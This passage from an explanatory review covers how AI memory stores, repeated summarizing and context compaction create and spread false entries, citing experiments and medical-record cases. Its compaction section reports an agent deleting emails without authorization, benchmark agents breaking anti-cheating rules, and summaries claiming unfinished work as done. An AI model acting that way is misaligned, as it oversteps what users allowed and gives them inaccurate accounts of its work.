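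Zhan and colleagues adapted the instructions of existing systems but did not run the complete products, and they used another language model to classify the entries. Their results are good evidence that the wording of the instructions affects these errors, but do not show how often particular products make them.

### Entries about real users

Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT memory entries from people who had requested copies of their own data and donated them. GPT-4o rated how well the user's messages and earlier saved memories supported each entry. It classified 77% of the entries as restating or paraphrasing something in this material and 14% as following logically from it. It classified another 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicting the material.

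One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The guess is reasonable, but the user could have been asking on a friend's behalf. Another user asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, probably a fictional character, and ChatGPT recorded that the person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user had not mentioned that job, so it probably came from the assistant's reply.

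The weak and unsupported groups together make up 9% of the entries, or about 185. Some of these may be faithful. For instance, ChatGPT saved one user's name after the user uploaded a file for a cover letter, but GPT-4o could not see uploaded files. But earlier memories also counted as evidence, so one false entry could appear to support another. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time on average.

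Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users wrote. They measured this by counting shared words, so the figure is weaker evidence than the ratings. If a user wrote "My son has a fever", the false entry "User has a fever" would share three of its four words with that message.

The 96% figure for entries that ChatGPT saved without a command may be slightly too high. The researchers searched for commands using terms such as "remember" and "store", and the examples they list are all in English, although most participants lived outside the United States. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a later study of ChatGPT data, searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for spelling mistakes.

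The ChatGPT entries look far more reliable than those in HaluMem, but the two studies measured different things. HaluMem planted false remarks in its conversations, and the systems it tested saved many more entries. MemOS stored more than two entries for each round of dialogue, while ChatGPT saved about one for every 11 rounds, even counting only conversations that produced at least one memory. Dash and colleagues also judged only whether an entry had support when ChatGPT saved it, so an accurate entry would still count as well supported if it became outdated because ChatGPT missed a later change.

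## What repeated summarizing and rewriting does to stored information

Software often rewrites stored text, so a note or memory entry that was accurate at first can become false later. In a chain of summaries, each new document draws on the previous one. For example, a clinic might summarize a consultation note in a referral letter, and a hospital might then summarize the letter in its own file.

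Consolidation rewrites many memory entries into fewer, more general ones, usually repeatedly as new material arrives. Compaction happens within one long task, when an AI agent's working record approaches the limit of the language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The software then replaces the record with a summary, and the agent continues from there.

The patient in the invented consultation said that penicillin gave her a rash as a child. A letter might shorten this to "allergic to penicillin", and a later summary might turn that into "allergic to antibiotics". Each version stays close to the one before it, but the last could lead a doctor to withhold drugs she can take safely.

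### How small losses add up

If each rewrite keeps a fact intact with probability *p*, independently of the other rewrites, then the fact survives *n* rewrites with probability *p*^*n*.

| Chance of surviving one rewrite | After 10 rewrites | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

A system that keeps 98% of facts in each rewrite would lose about a third of them over 20 rewrites, even though it looks reliable in a single test.

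This model assumes that every fact is equally likely to be lost and that the risk is the same in each rewrite. It also assumes that a lost fact never returns, which is reasonable only if the software works from the latest version alone. If the software goes back to the source record each time, losses do not build up, and the fiftieth summary should contain 98% of the facts, just like the first.

Partial access to the source also helps. Suppose that each rewrite loses 2% of the facts still present, but a check against the source restores half of those that are missing. The share present, *s*, settles where losses and repairs balance:

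0.02 × *s* = 0.5 × (1 − *s*)

This gives *s* ≈ 96%, however many rewrites follow. The model covers only the survival of existing facts, not false statements that a rewrite adds.

### Experiments with chains of rewrites

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields of work. They asked the models to make an edit and then undo it, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. A perfect model would return the original document. Each step started from the previous step's output, so the models could not consult the original to repair earlier damage.

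After 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or garbled an average of 25% of the documents' content. The average for all 19 was 50%. Newer models have since replaced these, and the tasks were edits, so the percentages are not loss rates for summaries.

The results don't fit the simple model, which assumes a constant rate of loss. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after its first edit and reversal. At that rate, its score would have fallen to 56% after ten such pairs, but it scored 71.5%. About 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss came from pairs that each lowered the score by at least 10 percentage points. A document could stay almost intact through several edits and then lose much of its content in one, so an average survival rate doesn't reliably indicate the state of any particular file.

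Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Alterations can be harder to spot, because a changed amount in a ledger looks like any other, whereas a reader may notice a missing section.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran longer chains with smaller models, translating short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus in the story had been fined $50,000. After 50 rounds, the fine had been distorted into $50,000 in compensation paid to the bus, and the story included a fabricated explosion on the road.

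To measure this drift, another model split each new version into single claims and checked them against the original text. This measure captures additions and changes but not omissions. Texts drifted much less when translated through French, German or Dutch than through Thai. When two models shared the work and each round passed through both French and Thai, the original supported only 6.3% of the claims by the tenth round and 4% by the hundredth. Almost all the loss therefore occurred in the first ten rounds, rather than at a constant rate.

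Translation adds its own errors, so Mohamed and colleagues also had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles in English. Agreement with the original still declined, even though the models were told to preserve the full meaning.

Stricter instructions slowed the drift in the translation chains, as did a lower temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, probably because the model had reached a wording that it kept reproducing. The models were small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters, so larger ones may drift more slowly.

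### Consolidating lessons in a memory store

Some AI agents keep written lessons from past tasks and revise them after each new one. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes agents better, using 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and attempted the same puzzles with those lessons in its input.

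When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle instead, it solved only ten of the 19 puzzles, or about 53%, by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the body gives 54% as the share it solved.) Access to the source probably explains part of the difference, since the model had every solution in its input during the single pass, but each later update in the other method covered one puzzle and left it with only its own earlier lessons for the rest.

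A fall from 100% may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers chose puzzles the model was already solving. They also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory on some attempts but not all. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. The last two figures are the fairest to compare, because both come from runs with memory and the choice of puzzles favours neither.

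Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 updates.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
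| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

They describe rewriting in place as the most damaging single step, but the table supports this only loosely. Banning edits and deletions while keeping the earlier lessons visible recovered 6.8 points of the 33.4-point gap. Hiding the earlier lessons recovered another 20 points. An early mistake therefore seems to cause much of its harm by influencing later lessons, even if nobody edits the old text. An add-only design such as Mem0's 2026 version would not prevent this if the model reads the old entries while writing new ones.

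Even with the earlier lessons hidden, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with the raw records, because some information is lost the first time a model turns an example into a lesson. A later section considers keeping raw records as a remedy.

### Why the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes, one of which is wrong grouping. The puzzles belonged to six types, and a useful lesson has to draw on examples of the same type. An agent that could choose when to consolidate took 71 steps, covering 568 examples, before its store of raw examples included all six types. When the software forced the agent to consolidate at every step, the agent often combined examples of different types into one lesson.

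Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, some tasks require the agent to pick up an object and put it somewhere, while others also require cleaning the object in between. An over-general lesson from one kind of task misled the agent on the other. In a sequence of 15 simulated science tasks, a memory built up across all the tasks gathered over-general entries at about five times the rate of memories written separately for each task. A language model labelled which entries were over-general.

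The remaining cause is overfitting, which means learning the details of particular examples instead of the general method. When the researchers repeatedly gave the agent puzzles of one kind, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

More capable agents had similar trouble. Zhang and colleagues let four recent models manage their own memories through a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete entries.

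| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Comparing the last score with the best one overstates the decline, because the best of many fluctuating scores is partly luck. Two models finished with lower scores than they had without memory, one finished with the same score, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points higher.

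Longer inputs do not explain the decline. Padding the model's input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

The study shows that repeated rewriting can distort stored text until it misleads the model that reads it. But these memories are all lessons about how to do tasks, so the study does not measure invented facts about people or events. Dropping a condition could plausibly do similar damage to personal information, for example by turning "penicillin gave her a rash as a child" into "allergic to antibiotics". To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to give a system known facts about a person and check them after each consolidation.

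### Instructions lost in compaction

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that after compaction, the agent normally sends the model only the compacted text for the rest of the session, so the model no longer receives anything the summary left out. Compaction can happen several times in one task. According to *Slipstream* (2026), many agent systems compact well before the context window is full, because models get worse at using their input as it gets longer.

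An agent can often recover lost details of its work by reopening its files, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programming tasks in which the agent had to recreate an existing program. The opening message contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet.

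On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the models had explicit instructions to keep constraints. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.51 rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73.

The first summary kept 69% of the rules, and 36% survived ten compactions. If every summary had kept 69% of what remained, less than 3% would have survived. A rule that survives one summary may be likely to survive the next. The mix of runs probably changed too, because only runs with many compactions contribute to the later figures.

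The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so losing a rule did not cause it. They suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, provide better evidence that a lost instruction can change what an agent does. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them when a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletion.

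The summary dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in two of the 25 where the summary kept the instruction (8%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

Agents can also overstep when their instructions are intact, so the comparison with behaviour before compaction is important. For example, OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Wang and colleagues used an older open model, gpt-oss-120b, so the 30% figure does not describe current products.

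### Why the published loss rates disagree

In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which proposes a rival way to store information, reports that compaction destroyed 60% of facts and 54% of project constraints. Salle and colleagues, by contrast, found that summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints they identified in 44 real coding sessions.

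These studies used different kinds of constraint. Wang and colleagues inserted hand-written instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, many of them stitched together from unrelated conversations. An instruction unrelated to most of the surrounding text is easy to leave out. On one set of conversations, retention also fell as the histories grew, from about 90% at 10,000 tokens. When Wang and colleagues used constraints that already appeared in real software requests, no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

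The 81% survival rate in the coding sessions includes descriptions of what the user wanted built. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of these feature requirements, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without a record of what it must not do. A language model judged which constraints had survived, and a different judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

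### New claims and altered instructions

A summary can also change the meaning of what it keeps. In one of Wang and colleagues' email sessions, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. The summary distorted the request, because the user had mentioned deletion but had not authorized it.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports similar changes of status. It used tasks that an agent had already completed without compaction. When agents had to continue from a summary, they succeeded on 68.5% of the tasks with the best summarizing model. Some of the failures might have happened without compaction too, because an agent does not always succeed twice at the same task. In one case study, all 12 summaries preserved the central fact, but they differed in how well established they made it appear, and that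 difference separated quick successes from failures.

The most direct evidence of outright fabrication comes from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), which proposes a way to check summaries. The paper traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of those runs, the agent had acted on a particular entry in the summary. The paper then compares those entries with the outputs the agent had received before the summary.

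| Support in earlier outputs | Entries |
|---|---|
| No output supported the entry | 22 |
| An output contradicted the entry | 3 |
| An output supported the entry | 4 |

Twenty-five of the 35 failures followed a summary entry that was unsupported or contradicted. The summarizing model had apparently inferred something, and the agent treated the inference as an established fact. But the researchers looked only at failures. Successful runs may also contain unsupported entries, so the figures do not show how often summaries include them or how often they cause trouble. The failures also came from only ten task scenarios, some of which failed repeatedly in the same way.

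Summaries can also report unfinished work as done. In *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), a user of the coding tool Claude Code describes a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service. Results from two queries appeared on the screen, but the system stopped the script before it could save them. The compaction summary recorded both queries as completed, with their results. The user, a separate chat assistant, and a later session running on a different version of the model all accepted this. When the user opened the output file, it contained no successful results.

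The summary's error was again a distortion, because it presented output that had appeared briefly as a confirmed result. The report does not explain how the file came to contain 11 failed queries if the script had stopped before writing anything. The incident shows one way a false claim can pass between sessions, but one person's experience cannot show how common this is.

### Where summarizing works well

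Without compaction, an agent would have to stop when it reached its limit, so a summary may be useful even if it loses some information. Salle and colleagues made agents compact their records at limits ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed little across that range, although the lower limits meant many more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with early compaction on one test, which required agents to reproduce published research. It scored 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

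The tasks had a fixed goal, and the agents could reread the files where they saved their work. The survival model leaves out this kind of access to the source. However, saving a complete copy of the conversation to disk brought no measurable improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research test fell to about 0.24. Access to the source helps only if the agent recognizes that something is missing and looks for it.

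Written lessons can also help before repeated updates damage them. In Zhang and colleagues' household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 79% with lessons from a method called ACE. Supplying all the raw records raised this to 90%. But on AppWorld, a test of tasks done through everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE's lessons (74%) than with any selection of raw records (at most 70%). In a simulated online shop, another method succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from eight examples but 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

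How much a summary can safely leave out also depends on what someone later asks. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent using compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test, where a few findings were enough to answer each question. The same kind of agent scored 0.1 on a test where the answer depended on almost every line of the input.

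## Why a false entry survives once it is stored

A false entry can last for years even if no software rewrites it. In the invented conversation described earlier, an AI assistant saved "User has a dog" about a woman who does not own one. Five things help such an entry survive: readers have no source to compare it with, retrieval selects entries for relevance, not truth, the model takes its input as given, later records seem to confirm the entry, and corrections miss it or its copies.

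### No source to compare it with

Anyone who doubts the entry has to check it against the original conversation, which is impossible if the user or the company has deleted it. Some medical scribe software also deletes recordings automatically. Once the recording of the telephone consultation is gone, "Chest clear on listening" may be the only account of what the doctor did.

Keeping the source does not help much if nothing links the entry to it, because disproving a false entry then takes much more work than confirming a true one. To confirm a true entry, a reader needs only one passage that supports it. To show that the dog is a fabrication, the reader has to search everything the woman has ever told the assistant and find no mention of a dog. Provenance, which a later section covers, would narrow the search to a single message.

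### Retrieval selects for relevance

To find the entries closest in meaning to a question, memory software commonly compares their vectors, or lists of numbers, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *e*) / (|*q*| × |*e*|)

Here *q* is the vector for the question, *e* is the vector for the entry, and |*q*| and |*e*| are their lengths. The score is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings, whether or not the entry is true.

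A false entry such as "User has a dog" may go unread for months, because a user without a dog asks few questions about dogs. The assistant could then retrieve it when she asks about a holiday cottage or a weekend walk. Probably no other stored entry contradicts it, since people rarely tell an assistant which pets they do not own.

Fabrications also tend to be specific, which can help them match a specific question. If the woman asks which antibiotics to avoid, a false entry about an allergy to erythromycin would probably score higher than a true but vague one about a rash she had as a child. This follows from how the scoring works, but the studies discussed here did not test it.

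### The model takes its input as given

Once software has copied an entry into the model's input, the model tends to build on it. Early evidence came from mistakes that models made within a single answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. There were 500 questions each on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

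Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then explained their answer. When the answer was wrong, they made a false claim to support it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked about such claims in a separate session, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models often made claims they had enough knowledge to reject, perhaps to stay consistent with what they had already written.

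Asking the models to reason before answering prevented many wrong answers. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, about 95% of its errors included a claim that it could separately identify as false. Both models are now out of date, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that the models could not reliably answer in one step.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of earlier errors more directly. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored each answer on whether it changed the previous total by the right amount, so a model did not lose points for carrying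 an old error forward.

Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and making the model larger did not prevent this. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long histories well, with almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

Reasoning made a bigger difference. Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before answering stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found it did not refer to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. The input still contained the words and numbers needed to recalculate the total.

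A memory entry usually comes without its source, and the software supplies it for the model to use. The Qwen3 result therefore does not show that a reasoning model would question "User has a dog." Telling models to check their earlier answers was also unreliable. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models. It helped Gemma 3 models in early turns, but the checking made their answers longer, and accuracy later dropped sharply as the context window filled up.

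Adding numbers is far simpler than most agent work. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same problem in annotated records of failed runs from three agent tests. They estimated that earlier mistakes had led to further ones in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on the household tasks in ALFWorld. These estimates are subjective and cover only failed runs, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues (2025) in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

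### Agents copy the records they retrieve

Some agents store records of past tasks and use them as examples for new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver predicts a safe path for a car, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. For each new task, EHRAgent retrieved four past records, AgentDriver retrieved one, and the CIC-IoT Agent retrieved three.

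The researchers compared four rules for adding records to the store. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new record | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Records that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Records that passed a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

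Storing everything made two of the three agents worse than storing nothing new, and made almost no difference to the third. All three did best with the strict check. That check stood in for a human reviewer, but the researchers compared each output with the correct answer, so a real reviewer would probably let more errors through. Some errors in a store may be tolerable. EHRAgent's score nearly doubled with the language model's imperfect check, because the agent gained many useful examples along with the bad ones.

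The agents' outputs were most similar to the retrieved ones when the new task closely resembled the old one, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. The correlation alone does not prove the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

Another experiment with AgentDriver gives better evidence. The researchers let the agent retrieve the same records but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, and its advantage over the uncorrected version grew over time when the store kept every new record or only those a language model approved. In another test, they added errors to AgentDriver's starting examples. Its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, although it stored nothing new. A false record can therefore keep causing harm without being copied into new ones.

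These records were worked examples, which a model is more likely to imitate than a statement such as "User has a dog." The experiments show that a retrieved error can affect many later tasks, but they don't show how often a false fact about a person would have that effect.

### Later records seem to confirm it

Suppose the woman asks the assistant to suggest a weekend walk, and it recommends a riverside path "for you and your dog". She ignores the mention of a dog and asks about parking. The extractor then saves "User walks her dog by the river." The store now has two entries from different dates that agree.

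Agreement between records is good evidence only when the records are independent. If each record has a 10% chance of being false, two independent records have only a 1% chance of both being false. If the second record derives from the first, the chance that both are false is still about 10%. A reader who doesn't know where the records came from cannot tell which case applies.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a similar loop, which they call error reproduction, in agents that store lessons from their own work. A faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and the software saves a record of that action. When the agent later extracts lessons from its records, it may write the same faulty rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

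They split the loop into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the agent draws on a record it produced while a faulty rule was in its input. Let *α* be the chance that it then writes another faulty rule, and *η* the chance that the software stores that rule. The chance that all three things happen is

*q* × *α* × *η*

With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, this gives 18%. A check before storage lowers *η*, and leaving affected records out of the agent's input lowers *q*. The product is the probability for one round of rule-writing and does not predict whether errors will multiply over time.

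Wang and colleagues tested whether keeping the rules did harm by comparing agents that discarded them after each task with agents that stored them for later. Both kinds could write rules for the current task.

| Model and test | Success with rules discarded | Success with rules stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
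| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the rules gave better results in all four comparisons, but this does not establish that the same errors kept returning, because a stored rule can also do harm when it is irrelevant to a new task. The direct evidence that errors were reproduced is a set of associations between earlier and later rules, and the researchers identified suspect rules partly by whether agents using them succeeded less often.

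### Corrections miss the entry or its copies

If the woman tells the assistant that she has no dog, the software may add "User does not have a dog" and leave the old entry in place. The failed updates in HaluMem show that systems often do not record a change at all. Even if both entries are stored, a later search might retrieve only the false one.

Deleting the original entry does not remove entries derived from it, such as "User walks her dog by the river." Wang and colleagues make the same point about an agent's rules, where deleting a parent rule leaves its descendants in the store unless the software deletes them too. The more copies there are, the harder it is to remove them all. If a correction has a 90% chance of reaching each copy independently, it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of reaching all five copies of an entry.

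People also miss copies. A nurse interviewed for *Optimizing clinical documentation in virtual hospitals* described entering a phone call in the patient's record and reporting it to a colleague, then remembering that it also had to go into a spreadsheet. Another nurse said staff often had to shorten the text for the spreadsheet, so the two versions could differ. A search for the original wording would then miss the copy.

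### A traced case: Gemini plays Pokémon

In 2025, an independent developer connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the video game *Pokémon Blue*. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes how false information repeatedly delayed the agent.

At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. Several times, Gemini concluded that it needed the Tea, probably because its training data included material about the remakes, and it spent many hours looking for it.

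The software kept a list of the agent's actions and replaced it with a summary every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns, it compressed the existing summaries again. The agent's memory also held a main goal, two lesser goals and various contingency plans. Every 25 turns, a separate instance of Gemini read the same input as the agent and tried to point out hallucinations and other mistakes.

Comanici and colleagues use "context poisoning" for cases where false information about the game got into many parts of the input, including the goals and the summary. It could take a very long time to remove, and meanwhile the agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, the agent planned to walk in and out of a house in the hope that a guard would move. They do not say whether the Tea itself entered the summary, so the link between that mistake and the stored text is an inference.

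The case combines several of the causes described above. The summary replaced the detailed record of actions, which made a false statement harder to check. The goals and summary stayed in the input, so the agent read them again whenever it chose its next move. A false goal could also lead the agent to take new actions, and a later summary of those actions could repeat the false goal.

The reviewing model did not reliably break this cycle, and Comanici and colleagues even name that model as one source of the agent's fixations. Because it received the same input as the agent, its agreement was weak evidence that the information was true. The agent received current information about the game at every turn, so it had many chances to detect its mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, which suggests that the protection seen in the number-adding test does not extend to every kind of stored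 error.

In a second run, the developer told the agent to play as a complete beginner and ignore anything it knew about the game. This avoided some of the earlier hallucinations but may also have deprived the agent of useful knowledge. It also would not remove a false belief already in the summary. The report gives examples but no counts, so it does not show how often stored errors arose or how long they typically lasted.

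### Copied text in health records

Health records had similar problems before AI scribes became common. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed every electronic note that the Penn Medicine health system produced for adult patients from 2015 to 2020, more than 104 million notes about nearly two million people.

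Their program examined every run of ten consecutive words and marked it as a duplicate if it had appeared earlier in that patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. In four common types of note, the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. About 46% of the duplicated text came from a different author's note, so a statement could easily pass from one clinician to another.

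The method could not detect paraphrases, so it probably missed some repetition. But it also counted text from shared templates, which clinicians may not have copied from one another. The study covered a single health system and did not check whether any of the text was true, so it shows how widely statements can spread, but not how many false ones did.

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that staff copy old text because the software requires a new note for each encounter and copying keeps important facts visible in the latest one, not because they are careless. A doctor who sees ten patients in a day may face about 85 pages of existing text spread over 691 notes, so few doctors have time to find where a statement first appeared. Steinkamp and colleagues also warn of "viral copies of errata" that become impossible to correct because there are so many and the software offers no way to mark a statement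 as wrong.

Copied text that was true at first can also become false. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* points out that clinicians can copy old symptoms and examination findings into new notes, though these may have changed since. A line such as "Chest clear on listening" could then appear under several dates, as if several doctors had examined the patient.

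In the University of California, Davis study described earlier, a scribe's draft wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. The table shows how far such an error could spread.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A scribe's draft wrongly records diabetes | Documented in a real draft |
| The physician signs the note without removing it | Inferred |
| Another clinician copies the diagnosis into a new note | Inferred for this error, although Steinkamp and colleagues found copying between authors to be common |
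| A referral letter repeats it | Inferred |
| An insurer receives the letter or the diagnosis | Inferred |
| Software summarizes the file and lists diabetes | Inferred |
| The clinic corrects the first note but misses the copies | Inferred, although Steinkamp and colleagues warn of this problem |

Each inferred step is plausible, but the sources do not document a single false diagnosis moving along the whole path. The later steps would require no further mistake by a scribe. A language model that summarized the file faithfully would include the diabetes, and a hospital that received the letter would have no recording to check it against. If the clinic later corrected its own file, the hospital and the insurer would still have the old version until someone told them.

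### What removes false entries

Some false entries are harder to disprove than others. If a patient listed as diabetic has normal blood sugar and takes no diabetes medicine, a doctor may question the diagnosis. But no test would show that a patient did not have an episode of anxiety 20 years ago, so a false entry about one could last indefinitely.

Software can also use evidence from later tasks to decide which records to delete. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and the results had been poor on average. With a strict check of the results, EHRAgent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% and the CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge's mistakes led the software to delete useful records.

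Expiry can remove an entry without anyone judging it. In another test, Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved over a set period. With the strict check on new records, this reduced EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 302 and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

This kind of expiry depends on how often the software uses an entry, so a false entry that matches many questions would stay. A true entry about a drug allergy might disappear because the user rarely asks about medicines. Deleting entries after a fixed time would remove even frequently used errors, but it would also delete permanent facts unless someone renewed them.

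The person an entry describes is often best placed to notice a mistake. The woman would probably object if her assistant told her to bring dog food. She might not notice if it recommended shorter walks because of the dog but didn't mention the dog, since the advice would seem reasonable. A patient may find a false diagnosis by reading the file or when a new doctor asks about it, but the studies discussed here do not show how often this happens.

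### How many false entries build up

A simple model shows how creation and correction together determine the number of false entries in a store. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose software adds 10 false entries a month, and people or programs correct 5% of the existing ones each month. If *N* is the number at the start of a month, the number at the end is

*N* + 10 − 0.05 × *N*

If a store gains 10 false entries a month and 5% of the existing ones are corrected each month, the total levels off at 10 / 0.05 = 200, where corrections equal new entries. A store that starts empty would contain 92 false entries after a year and 191 after five years, so a test of a new system could greatly understate the long-term problem.

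The next table starts with a store that has already reached 200.

| Change | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Halve creation to 5 a month | 154 | 129 | 100 |
| Double correction to 10% a month | 128 | 108 | 100 |
| Do both | 92 | 62 | 50 |
| Delete all 200 once and change nothing else | 92 | 142 | 200 |

Halving the creation rate and doubling the correction rate eventually lead to the same number of stored false entries, but doubling correction gets there faster because it also clears old entries more quickly. The advantage of halving creation is that only five new false entries a month, instead of ten, can mislead someone before they are corrected. A single clean-up works well at first, but its benefit fades because the software keeps adding errors at the old rate.

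Copying would raise the total. If every 100 false entries also produced two more each month, the total would settle at 10 / (0.05 − 0.02), or about 333. If they produced five or more, copying would add false entries at least as fast as corrections removed them, and the total would keep growing.

The model also gives every false entry the same chance of correction. Suppose instead that five of the ten new entries each month are obvious, with a 10% monthly chance of correction, and the other five are subtle, with a 1% chance. The store would eventually hold 50 obvious entries and 500 subtle ones. About 91% of its false entries would then be the kind people rarely notice, even though the software creates both kinds at the same rate.

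## How fabricated statements are detected

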